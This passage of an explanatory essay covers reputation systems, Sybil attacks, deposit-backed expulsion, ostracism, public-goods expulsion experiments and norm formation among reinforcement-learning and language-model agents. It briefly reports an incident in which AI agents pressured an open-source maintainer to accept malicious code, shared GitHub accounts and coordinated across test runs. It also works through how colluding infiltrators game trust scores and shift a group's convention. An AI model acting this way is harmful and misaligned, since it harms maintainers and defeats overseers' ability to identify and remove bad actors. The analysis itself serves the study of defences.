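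Friedman and Resnick's answer is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established members, who cheat it with some probability *d*. Suppose α is 0.1, so members stay for ten rounds on average. An established member who cheats another gains 1 immediately. With probability 0.9 it is still there in the next round, now as a newcomer. Nine times in ten it then meets an established member, and being cheated costs it 2, because it loses 1 instead of gaining 1. It also gives up a one-in-ten chance of meeting a newcomer from whom it could have taken an extra 1. Cheating therefore does not pay if

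0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) × *d* ≥ 1,

which requires a *d* of at least 0.585. Established members must cheat newcomers in more than half of their encounters. An honest newcomer can expect to lose about 0.05 in its first round, while an established member can expect to gain 1.06.

The average payoff across the population is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 in this example, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and members occasionally make mistakes. The average loss is small, but newcomers bear it, and they recover part of it only if they stay long enough to cheat later arrivals.

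Suspicion also does harm that the model doesn't include. Friedman and Resnick cite an online support group for parents of premature babies, which a girl deceived for months. The group began checking that its roughly 400 members really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich members from cheating may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. With a blind signature, the intermediary can sign a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows who has received a pseudonym but not which one. Members stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by taking a new name, although the group again needs an authority that can tell people apart.

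### Turning ratings into trust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed a way to exclude members gradually, without a vote, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks in which some members supplied fake files. Members rate the people they have downloaded from, and the system combines the ratings into one score per member. Members seldom download from those with low scores.

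Member *i* first subtracts its bad downloads from member *j* from its good ones to get *s_ij*. It treats negative results as zero and divides each rating by the sum of all its ratings:

*c_ij* = max(*s_ij*, 0) / Σ_k max(*s_ik*, 0).

Each member has exactly one unit of trust to distribute, so an infiltrator cannot help an accomplice by giving it a thousand good ratings. A member with no positive ratings to give passes its unit to a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders.

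The system then weights each rating by the score of the member who gave it. Since those scores depend on other ratings, it repeats the calculation until they settle:

***t***(new) = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ ***t***(old) + *a* ***p***.

Here ***t*** is the list of scores, *C* is the table of the *c_ij*, and *C*ᵀ***t*** adds up the weighted ratings each member receives. The list ***p*** divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted members, and *a* is the share of all trust that returns to them at each step.

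Suppose a network has two honest members, A and B, and two colluding ones, X and Y. Only A is pre-trusted, and *a* is 0.2. A has had eight good and two bad downloads from B, and three bad ones from Y. B rates A at 3 and X at 1, because X supplied one genuine file as cover. After normalisation, A gives all its trust to B, while B gives 0.75 to A and 0.25 to X. X and Y rate only each other, so each gives the other all its trust.

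| Step | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.544 | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| Final | 0.385 | 0.308 | 0.171 | 0.137 |

Y has supplied only bad files, yet it ends up with 14 per cent of the trust. B's rating of X gives the pair about 0.062 at each step. X and Y pass their trust back and forth and lose a fifth of it each time, so their total settles at 0.062/0.2, or 0.31. If they had rated nobody, X would have 0.08 and Y nothing. If *a* were zero, no trust would leave the pair, and they would eventually hold all the trust in the network. If B had never rated X positively, both would have a score of zero, however highly they rated each other.

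Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 good members, three of them pre-trusted, plus malicious ones. Good members supplied a fake file by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When 40 per cent of members were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it.

Malicious members did better when they behaved well some of the time. In a network with 20 malicious and 53 good members, they did the most damage when half the files they supplied were genuine. At that level, 28 per cent of downloads were fake. They achieved more fake downloads for each genuine upload when some of them supplied only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to accomplices who supplied fakes. For 500 genuine uploads, this produced around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each malicious member supplied both genuine and fake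 files.

These simulations assumed that the system calculated the scores correctly. In the full design, several members calculate each score and a majority vote settles disagreements, so a coalition of more than 40 per cent of the network could influence the results.

New names are a problem even when trust scores are calculated correctly. Under EigenTrust, a newcomer and a known cheat can both have a score of zero, so an expelled member gains nothing by returning. But honest newcomers need a chance to earn trust, so the simulated network sent 10 per cent of downloads to members with a score of zero. Kamvar and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by creating thousands of accounts and replacing each one after it sends a single fake file. If 1,000 such accounts and ten honest newcomers were all equally likely to be chosen, the honest newcomers would together receive about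 one in a thousand of all downloads.

Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new accounts harder to create by requiring the solution to a puzzle that a computer cannot solve, such as reading text in an image. A network of software agents could not use that test, because its legitimate members are computers too.

### Scores that extra accounts cannot improve

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric reputation formula can make extra accounts useless. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are.

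An attacker can match the score of the network's most trusted member under any symmetric formula by copying the entire network, with an invented account in place of every member and the same ratings among the copies. The copy of the most trusted member has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the result, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even from an attacker who adds only one account.

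EigenTrust is not symmetric, because it treats pre-trusted members differently. In the example above, though, this alone does not stop X from using Y to hold on to trust, which raises X's score from 0.08 to 0.17.

Some asymmetric methods do better. One limits how much trust can pass through each rating and scores a member by how much can reach it from a chosen starting member. All the trust that reaches X from A must pass through B's rating of X, so X cannot increase it by adding accounts behind itself. X may still improve its rank by withholding ratings through which trust reached its rivals. Loiseau lists another method, PathRank, as resistant to both kinds of manipulation. PathRank scores members by their shortest path from the starting member, so X can cut off only members that are farther away and already rank below it.

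These methods require someone to choose a starting member, and two members who choose different ones may disagree about whom to exclude. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is designed instead to tolerate Sybil identities by limiting how much an attacker can gain from them.

### Removal backed by a deposit

Friedman and Resnick also suggest, in a footnote, that each new name could come with a bond, which the member loses if a central authority finds that it broke the rules. Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses deposits without such an authority. It restricts slashing, the taking of deposits as punishment, to offences that anyone can prove from signed messages.

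Ethereum's members, called validators, each deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. They propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. Each vote is weighted by the validator's deposit, or stake, so splitting the money among a hundred accounts adds no voting power.

A validator breaks the rules if it signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two votes that contradict each other in ways the protocol defines. Once a block includes both signed messages as evidence, every other validator can check the signatures and reach the same verdict. The protocol then expels the offender without a vote on its guilt.

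The expelled validator also loses part of its stake. In Ethereum's consensus specification, the Pectra upgrade of May 2025 set the immediate penalty at 1/4,096 of the stake, down from 1/32. About 18 days later, the validator pays a second penalty:

stake × min(1, 3*S* / *T*),

where *S* is the total stake of validators slashed in the 36 days or so before this second penalty, and *T* is the stake of all validators. That period begins about 18 days before the validator's own expulsion, so it covers offences on both sides of it. For a validator with 32 ether, the immediate penalty is about 0.008 ether. If validators with 1 per cent of all stake offend in the same period, the second penalty is 0.96 ether. If they hold a third of all stake, it is the entire 32.

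When a single validator signs twice, it is often an accident, such as when an operator runs a backup machine with the same key. A coalition needs about a third of the stake to make the network finalise two conflicting histories, so the heaviest penalty applies only to offences on that scale. But the formula doesn't account for intent, so if many honest validators ran the same faulty program and it made them all sign twice, they would lose as much stake as attackers.

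Forfeiting a deposit makes it more expensive for an expelled agent to return under a new name. This matters because, under suicide revocation, a false accusation benefited an attacker that could replace its infiltrator cheaply. On Ethereum, however, an offender loses very little unless many offend together, so returning after a lone offense costs little.

Slashing cannot punish agents that are merely distrusted, because there is no pair of contradictory signatures to use as proof. The infiltrators in the purchasing team could choose an overpriced supplier every week and sign each order only once. To punish them, someone would have to judge whether they had a good reason for the choice. If the members decided this by vote, a majority coalition could take the deposits of honest members, and false accusations would become more profitable. A validator that stops responding may also just have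 lost its connection, and Ethereum penalises silence separately from slashing, usually by a small amount.

### Accounts and owners among AI agents

AI agents make it especially hard to infer the number of members from the number of accounts, because software can fill in a registration form thousands of times. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and reported that about 17,000 people owned these accounts, an average of 88 each. If each account had carried one removal vote, the average owner would have had 88 votes. Wiz also found that the site neither limited how quickly an owner could register agents nor checked that an account belonged to an AI.

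Agents can also share accounts. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack on the software supply chain during cybersecurity testing. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that agents pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. They used GitHub accounts that other agents had created, and they coordinated across test runs through public code repositories.

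A maintainer in that position cannot tell from the account names how many agents are involved. Blocking one account does not remove an agent that can switch to another, and an account's trust record is little help in judging an agent that has just started using it. A lasting ban would have to apply to whoever runs the agents. But these agents had created accounts themselves, so limiting each operator to one account would work only if the site could trace each registration to its operator.

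## Expulsion votes among people: Athens and the public-goods experiments

From 487 BC, the citizens of Athens could exile one man a year by ostracism. They first decided whether to hold a vote. If they agreed, each citizen later handed in a piece of broken pottery, an ostrakon, with a name scratched on it. Nobody had to bring a charge, and the man named had no chance to defend himself. The University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens* gives a probable quorum of 6,000 votes. The man with the most votes had ten days to leave and had to stay away for ten years, but he kept his property and could resume public life when he returned. A well-known Athenian could not return under a new name, which an expelled software agent may be able to do.

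Because exile did not require a majority, a small organised group could decide the result. Suppose 5,500 citizens split their votes evenly among ten politicians, giving each 550. If another 500 all name one of these ten, he has 1,050 votes and goes into exile.

Some evidence suggests that groups did organise. The catalogue *Athenian Agora XXV* includes 191 ballots that the archaeologist Oscar Broneer found in a well on the slope of the Acropolis. Almost all name Themistocles, a general in the wars against Persia. According to Dickinson College Commentaries, most are the bases of drinking cups, and Themistocles was exiled in 472/1 BC. Only a few people wrote the ballots. The American School of Classical Studies at Athens sorts them by handwriting and attributes one cup base, recorded as *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos*, to "Hand E".

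Historians disagree about why anyone prepared these ballots. Damen (2022), in *HIST 1100*, a set of university course notes, argues that most Athenians could barely write, so party workers wrote ballots for them and threw the surplus down the well. However, Sickinger (2017), in *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*, published more than 150 other ballots from the mid-480s and treats them as further evidence of Athenian literacy. If most voters could write, the ready-made ballots may have been a convenience, or a way for Themistocles' opponents to concentrate votes on him. A scribe who sold ballots could also have left a similar pile. Unlike Sybil identities, these ballots did not create extra voters, and at most they helped real voters act together.

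### A game in which keeping one's money pays

Economists can use the public-goods game to compare how groups behave with and without a given rule, a comparison nobody can make for Athens and ostracism. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who contributed nothing. The table shows what one player earns.

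| The player's choice | The other three contribute everything | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute all 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Keep all 20 | 44 | 20 |

A player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do. But if all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 instead of 32. When people play repeatedly, they usually start by contributing a fair amount and then give less and less.

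### Sixteen players and a vote after each period

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested whether a removal vote could prevent this decline. They had 128 students at Brown University play in groups of 16 for 15 periods. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per period, and every dollar put in the common account paid 0.2 to each member. Each player would earn 32 per period if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed. Players could not talk and were identified only by letters, but a screen showed exactly how much each player had contributed.

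In the expulsion version, players could vote to remove any members of their group after every period except the last. If at least half of the current members voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game, and each member who had voted for the removal paid 0.25, worth about one US cent. Unsuccessful votes cost nothing, but everyone saw how many votes each player had received.

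The second group played the same game with only 5 experimental dollars each per period and no votes. At a return of 0.2, five members who all contributed would only get their money back, and the group never grew large enough to profit if everyone contributed. Most of its members soon contributed nothing and earned about 5 per period. A player expelled after the first period from an otherwise fully cooperative group would therefore lose 27 per period for 14 periods. That is about 13 US dollars, compared with the roughly 25 US dollars the average student earned in a session of two games.

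| Game | Average contribution in period 1 | Later contributions | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 67% | 31% in period 3, 8% in period 15 | none |
| Vote, after a game without one | 83% | 98% in period 12 | 4.5 |
| Vote, first game | 87% | 90–94% up to period 14 | 2.25 |
| Vote, second game | 95% | 100% in periods 10–13 | 1.25 |

The contribution figures for the games with a vote cover only the main group. Average earnings were also higher in every game with a vote than in any game without one, even including the players in the second group.

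The groups expelled only the lowest contributor, sometimes along with the next lowest. Expelled players had contributed an average of just over 6 of their 10 dollars in the period before they left, so they were usually not complete free riders. Players who could vote did not vote against anyone on 73 per cent of occasions. Many low contributors raised their contributions after receiving a few votes and so avoided expulsion. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that each vote against a player raised that player's next contribution by roughly 0.4 experimental dollars.

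Purely selfish players who knew that everyone else was selfish would never have voted. Nobody could expel them in the last period, so they would keep their money then whatever had happened before. Voters would therefore pay for an expulsion just before the last period without gaining anything from it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Every player had a reason to abstain, like the five cars that would each rather let others vote. But enough students were willing to pay to remove a free rider that the threat of expulsion was credible. The price was one cent, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have paid more.

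Contributions fell sharply in period 15, when there was no further vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion had driven most of the earlier cooperation, and that relying on this fear gave members little chance to learn to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested a single expulsion vote, held after round 5 of 15. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

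### Smaller groups and second-hand reports

A group of 16 can lose a member without much harm, but expulsions cost the remaining members more in the groups of six used in Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, an experiment with 96 students in Bonn. Every token contributed paid 0.6 to each member, so each member of a fully cooperative group of six earned 36 tokens per period, compared with 30 in a group of five. Each member had one vote per period, and three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. An expelled player still received 10 tokens per period but took no further part in the game.

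Over ten periods, the 16 groups expelled 33 people, about a third of all players. Nearly half of the expulsions came in the first two periods. The remaining members then contributed more than 80 per cent of their tokens. Even with expelled players counted as contributing zero, the average was around 70 per cent, well above the average in the ordinary game. The published version, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010), reports significantly higher contributions in all but the first and last periods, and a positive overall effect on earnings.

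The voters in these experiments could see the contributions for themselves. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) studied voters who had to rely on other people's reports. Their 216 participants played in groups of four, changing partners every round. After each round, a player could send a note about one partner to the people that partner would meet next. In one version, the recipients could then vote to exclude someone for a single round, and two votes were enough.

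Over six rounds, players contributed an average of 17.5 out of 60 points in the basic game, 29.8 when they could send notes, and 42.9 when they could also exclude people. The last figure counts excluded players' contributions as zero. Exclusion initially reduced earnings because there were fewer contributors, but by the sixth round individual and group earnings were highest in the game with exclusion. Excluded players gave an average of 2.86 points more after they returned than before they were excluded, compared with a rise of 0.26 among the others. Part of that difference may reflect how little the excluded players had given before.

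Players had little reason to lie in their notes, because they would never meet the same partner again in that game. The experiment therefore shows that honest reports can replace direct observation, but no one in it had a reason to get an innocent player excluded.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided whether to include an expulsion rule. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* let groups choose. Many adopted a rule even when it was costly, and support grew over time.

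### When people punish those who give most

Some people punish generous members as well as free riders. Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 students in 16 cities play ten rounds of their four-player game, with and without punishment. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else, and nobody learned who had punished them. In Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, students mostly punished people who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they also heavily punished people who had contributed as much or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment.

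Groups contributed less where such punishment was common. With punishment available, students in Boston contributed an average of 18 tokens out of 20, while those in Athens contributed 5.7. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

Revenge probably explains part of this. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, perhaps because they suspected those contributors of having punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across 16 student groups, so they don't show what caused the difference.

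The same hostility seems to have had little effect on expulsion votes. A few students in Cinyabuguma's experiment voted against high contributors but never removed one. In the Bonn experiment, contributing more than the others did not measurably change a member's risk of expulsion, and Feinberg and colleagues report that no group excluded its highest contributor. One resentful player could impose a fine, but expulsion took several votes. If each of 15 colleagues independently had a one-in-ten chance of acting against a generous member, the chance of at least one fine would be 79 per cent, while the chance of at least eight votes for expulsion would be about one in 30,000.

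This protection disappears if group members share the resentment. Parks and Stone (2010), in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members From the Group*, found that some people wanted to remove members who gave a lot and took little. The expulsion experiments also took place in the United States and Germany, and antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston and below the median in Bonn. Students in Muscat or Athens might have used the expulsion vote differently.

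### Warnings and small fines before expulsion

Communities that manage shared land or water seldom begin by expelling rule-breakers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared such communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and found that those whose arrangements lasted generally used graduated sanctions, in which the penalty depended on how serious the offence was and whether the person had offended before. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, for example, a guard might demand some saké from a villager caught cutting plants out of season, while the most serious penalties included banishment.

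A small first penalty shows the offender and everyone else that rule-breaking is noticed. It also allows for mistakes and emergencies. A farmer who takes water out of turn to save a dying crop may follow the rules again the next week, but might resent a ruinous fine. If the group expelled the farmer, it would also lose a worker. Proposals for graduated sanctions in swarms of AI agents follow similar reasoning.

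Suppose a monitor wrongly finds fault with an honest member in one inspection out of ten, and catches a guilty member in eight out of ten. If the group expels people after one adverse finding, it will remove 65 per cent of honest members within ten inspections. If it waits for three findings, it will remove 7 per cent, but a guilty member will last 3.75 inspections on average instead of 1.25. Waiting makes sense if each offence does limited harm, but it may not if a single offence can do serious harm.

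Failed expulsion votes in Cinyabuguma's experiment worked much like a first warning, and Feinberg's one-round exclusion was milder than permanent removal. Solda and Villeval found that cooperation and forgiveness after a temporary exclusion depended on what people thought the punishers had intended, as well as on the exclusion's length.

### When the group cannot see who contributed

Expulsion worked well in these experiments partly because the voters had accurate evidence. The computer showed Cinyabuguma's students the true amount each person had contributed, so, unlike the purchasing agents, they could not misjudge it.

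Even a small error rate could have changed the results. Suppose the screen showed one full contribution in a hundred as zero. With 16 members and 14 votes, that would produce about two false readings per game, nearly as many as the people the groups expelled. Requiring votes from half the members to expel someone would provide little protection, because everyone would see the same false figure. A wrongly accused member could not respond to a warning by giving more, since they would already be giving everything.

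Imperfect evidence can still deter a member who wants to stay. In the 16-player game, a player who keeps all their money for a period gains 8 experimental dollars, while being expelled after the first period costs up to 378. If the others continue to cooperate, keeping the money does not pay when it raises the chance of expulsion by more than about two percentage points. With only one period left, expulsion costs at most 27, so the chance must rise by about 30 points to deter the player.

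An infiltrator may value something outside the game more than staying in the group. If sabotage were worth 400 to a player, even certain expulsion would not deter that player. The infiltrator could also contribute everything until it acted. Many of the Brown students behaved similarly without being told to deceive. In period 14, their records looked much like those of people who would have cooperated without a vote, and the difference became visible only in period 15.

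## How artificial agents come to share and enforce a rule

Most people already believe that members of a group should contribute, so the students in the expulsion experiments did not have to invent the rule they enforced. Programs that learn from scratch start without such a rule, so researchers can use them to study how a group learns to enforce a rule and how one can arise without anyone writing it.

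### Practising on a pointless taboo

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn it more reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed eight agents at a time in a simulated field of coloured berries. An agent gets 4 points for each berry it eats. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 time steps later, when it cuts the value of further berries to 1 point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and cannot easily tell which one poisoned it.

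Agents can also fire a beam at one another, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. In one version of the game, eating a pink berry is taboo. The other agents see an agent that eats one change colour, and whoever hits this marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20. An agent therefore gains on average from firing at a suspect only if the suspect is marked more than 57 per cent of the time. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, so the group benefits only if punishment changes later behaviour.

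Agents learned to avoid the pink berries only when the taboo was in place, because a loss of 35 points soon after the meal is much easier to learn from than a delayed loss of 3 points per berry. Once they had learned, the group earned more in total, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

In a third version, Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry. For part of the training, groups with this "silly rule" earned more points than groups with only the useful rule, even though their agents spent points punishing something that hurts nobody. The researchers compared 15 populations under each set of rules over ten periods of training. The silly-rule groups were significantly ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

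The order in which the agents learned explains the benefit. They first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones. They started to avoid the taboo berries only after punishment had become reliable. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives the group more offenders to practise on. Later in training, the silly-rule groups ate fewer taboo berries in total, although their fields contained twice as many.

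The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by putting them one at a time in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule punished a marked agent more readily and avoided the pink berry more than agents trained without the rule. An early version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), describes another benefit of silly rules, from a 2019 simulation. Silly rules that placed little burden on members gave them more chances to see whether their group still enforced its rules, which helped them decide whether to stay.

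In these experiments the agents learned to obey and enforce taboos that the researchers had chosen, and the game marked every offender without error. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare an act unlawful but citizens had to enforce the judgement themselves.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies agents without a law speaker. In one of its two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Every agent does better by eating while others plant.

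An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can recognise a likely free rider. Agents can again fire a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target from the game for 25 steps, without a vote.

Nothing in the game labels any colour as wrong. Each agent learns what the group disapproves of as follows:

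1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. All agents can read these records.
2. Each agent uses them to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a picture of the scene whether the group would fire.
3. When an agent fires, it receives a bonus if its classifier puts the probability at 0.5 or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, usually twice the size of the bonus.
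4. The agent learns from its berries, injuries, bonuses and penalties together. It comes to fire at the agents that others fire at, and to avoid doing whatever draws fire.

A slight tendency in the early records can be enough to start a norm. Agents hold their fire far more often than they shoot, so the researchers give the two outcomes equal total weight in training. For a situation *c*, a well-trained classifier's output is then approximately

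Ψ(*c*) = P(*c* | shot) / (P(*c* | shot) + P(*c* | no shot)).

The output reaches 0.5 once agents shoot in that situation more often than they do on average. Suppose they fire in 3 per cent of all encounters but, by chance, in 4 per cent of encounters with grey agents. The output for grey agents is about 0.57, so every agent earns a bonus for shooting them, and the gap is wider in the next records. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

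Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier planted more than half the field in a single colour on average, and earned more than groups without it, even after losses from punishment. They fired about as often as the other groups, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they shot. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the classifier also raised earnings. Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves gained less from it, probably because they had fewer examples.

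### How the same method preserves a bad rule

The bandwagon effect amplifies whatever the agents happen to do early. In some runs they planted a lot of blue berries and punished free riders, so their classifiers learned to treat blue planters as acceptable, and the group settled on blue even though no agent prefers it. A field of red would double the reward per berry for half the agents without reducing the reward for the others. But the sanctions that stop free riders also stop agents from switching to red, because an agent that starts planting red in a blue field risks punishment long before red grows fast enough to make the switch worthwhile.

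The researchers also stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the pollution game, earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has stopped an offence, the records contain no new examples of it, and the classifier may stop classifying it as something the group punishes. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but also fixes each agent's idea of what the group disapproves of, including any mistakes.

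An infiltrator could exploit the method by choosing whom to punish. Suppose two of the 16 agents shoot every red planter they meet and nobody else, while the other 14 fire at random in 3 per cent of encounters. Honest red planters are then shot at in about 16 per cent of encounters, compared with under 3 per cent for other honest agents. All 14 honest agents will learn that the group disapproves of planting red and will earn bonuses for punishing it. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test infiltrators, but they warn that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

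### Language models that settle on a name

Language models learn many human conventions from their training text, so an experiment on how they form new ones needs a choice with no right answer. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt lists its last five meetings, with both players' choices and its own score. It does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

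All 24 agents nevertheless came to use the same letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed by the fifteenth round of play, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests, groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues found that agents almost always repeated their first choice if it had matched their partner's and switched if it had not. Each agent adjusted only to its recent partners, but a letter that became slightly more common produced more matches and so spread further.

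M won more often than Q, although new agents showed no significant preference between them. The preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) gives the counts for 40 groups of each model. M won in all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, all 40 of Llama 3.1, 36 of Llama 2 and 26 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three Llama results are far too uneven to be chance, but the Claude result is only weak evidence of a bias, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

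For Llama 3.1, the bias appeared by an agent's third meeting. An agent that had played M against its partner's Q in the first meeting, and Q against its partner's M in the second, chose M 85 per cent of the time in the third. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Repeated meetings turn this difference into a group-wide preference. A developer who tested only agents with no history would miss the bias.

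A published critique argued that the models might just be reproducing naming games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the critique overlooks the observed collective bias and tipping points. The researchers had also repeated the two-letter experiment with random six-character strings, and one string in each pair still tended to win. Familiarity with the game may explain why an agent copies its partner after a mismatch, but it seems less able to explain which of two meaningless strings wins.

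### A minority that changes the rule

Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. They gave every agent in each group a memory of only successful meetings on one letter, then added "committed" agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
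|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough because the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a shorter memory and a different time limit. Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people, in which the tipping point was about 25 per cent.

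A minority with little influence over a removal vote may therefore be able to change a convention. Suppose a group of 24 Claude agents expels members by a majority of 13 votes. To expel an innocent member, five infiltrators would need eight honest agents to vote with them. If honest agents misjudge an innocent colleague one time in ten, as in the purchasing team, this would happen less than once in 5,000 votes. But in the naming game, five committed agents were enough to convert the other 19.

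A vote against rule-breakers works only for a short time against such a minority. At first, the committed agents break the convention, and an alert group could remove them. As honest agents switch to the new letter, the committed agents fail to match their partners less often, so their mismatches no longer set them apart as clearly. The table below shows how often an agent would fail to match a randomly chosen partner in a group of 24 with five infiltrators.

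| Agents using the new letter | Infiltrator fails to match | Loyal user of the old letter fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 22% |
| 12 | 52% | 52% |
| 19 | 22% | 83% |

When half the group has switched to the infiltrators' rule, an infiltrator looks no worse than a loyal member. Later, when the group shares that rule, the infiltrators no longer break any rule, and the last members to keep the original one look like the offenders. A vote based on mismatches would then expel those loyal members.

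In the purchasing team, agents must accept the cheapest quote that meets the specification. An infiltrator might keep arguing that a proper specification includes next-day delivery, which only its favoured supplier offers. If the others adopt this reading, every inflated order complies with the rule, and the log contains no violation to vote on. An honest agent that still buys from a cheaper, slower supplier now appears to be at fault. A written rule that everyday practice cannot amend would make the change easier to notice, but members would still have to judge whether its proposer was acting in good faith.

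### Why the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the same game changes as groups grow. Running thousands of language-model agents would have taken too much computing power, so they first measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five meetings, including the empty history. They then used these probabilities to simulate large groups and checked that the results closely matched direct runs with the models.

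The experiments used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words with social associations. Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' preferences, sometimes created a preference where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

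Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can decide the outcome. In a group of 1,000, luck in individual meetings averages out. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

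d*x_k*/d*t* = −*x_k* + Σ_i Σ_j *x_i* *x_j* *P_k*(*i*, *j*),

where *x_k* is the share of agents with history *k*, and *P_k*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with history *i* moves to history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term counts agents leaving history *k*, and the sum counts those arriving. Nothing in the equation is random, so a group that starts with empty memories always ends in the same place.

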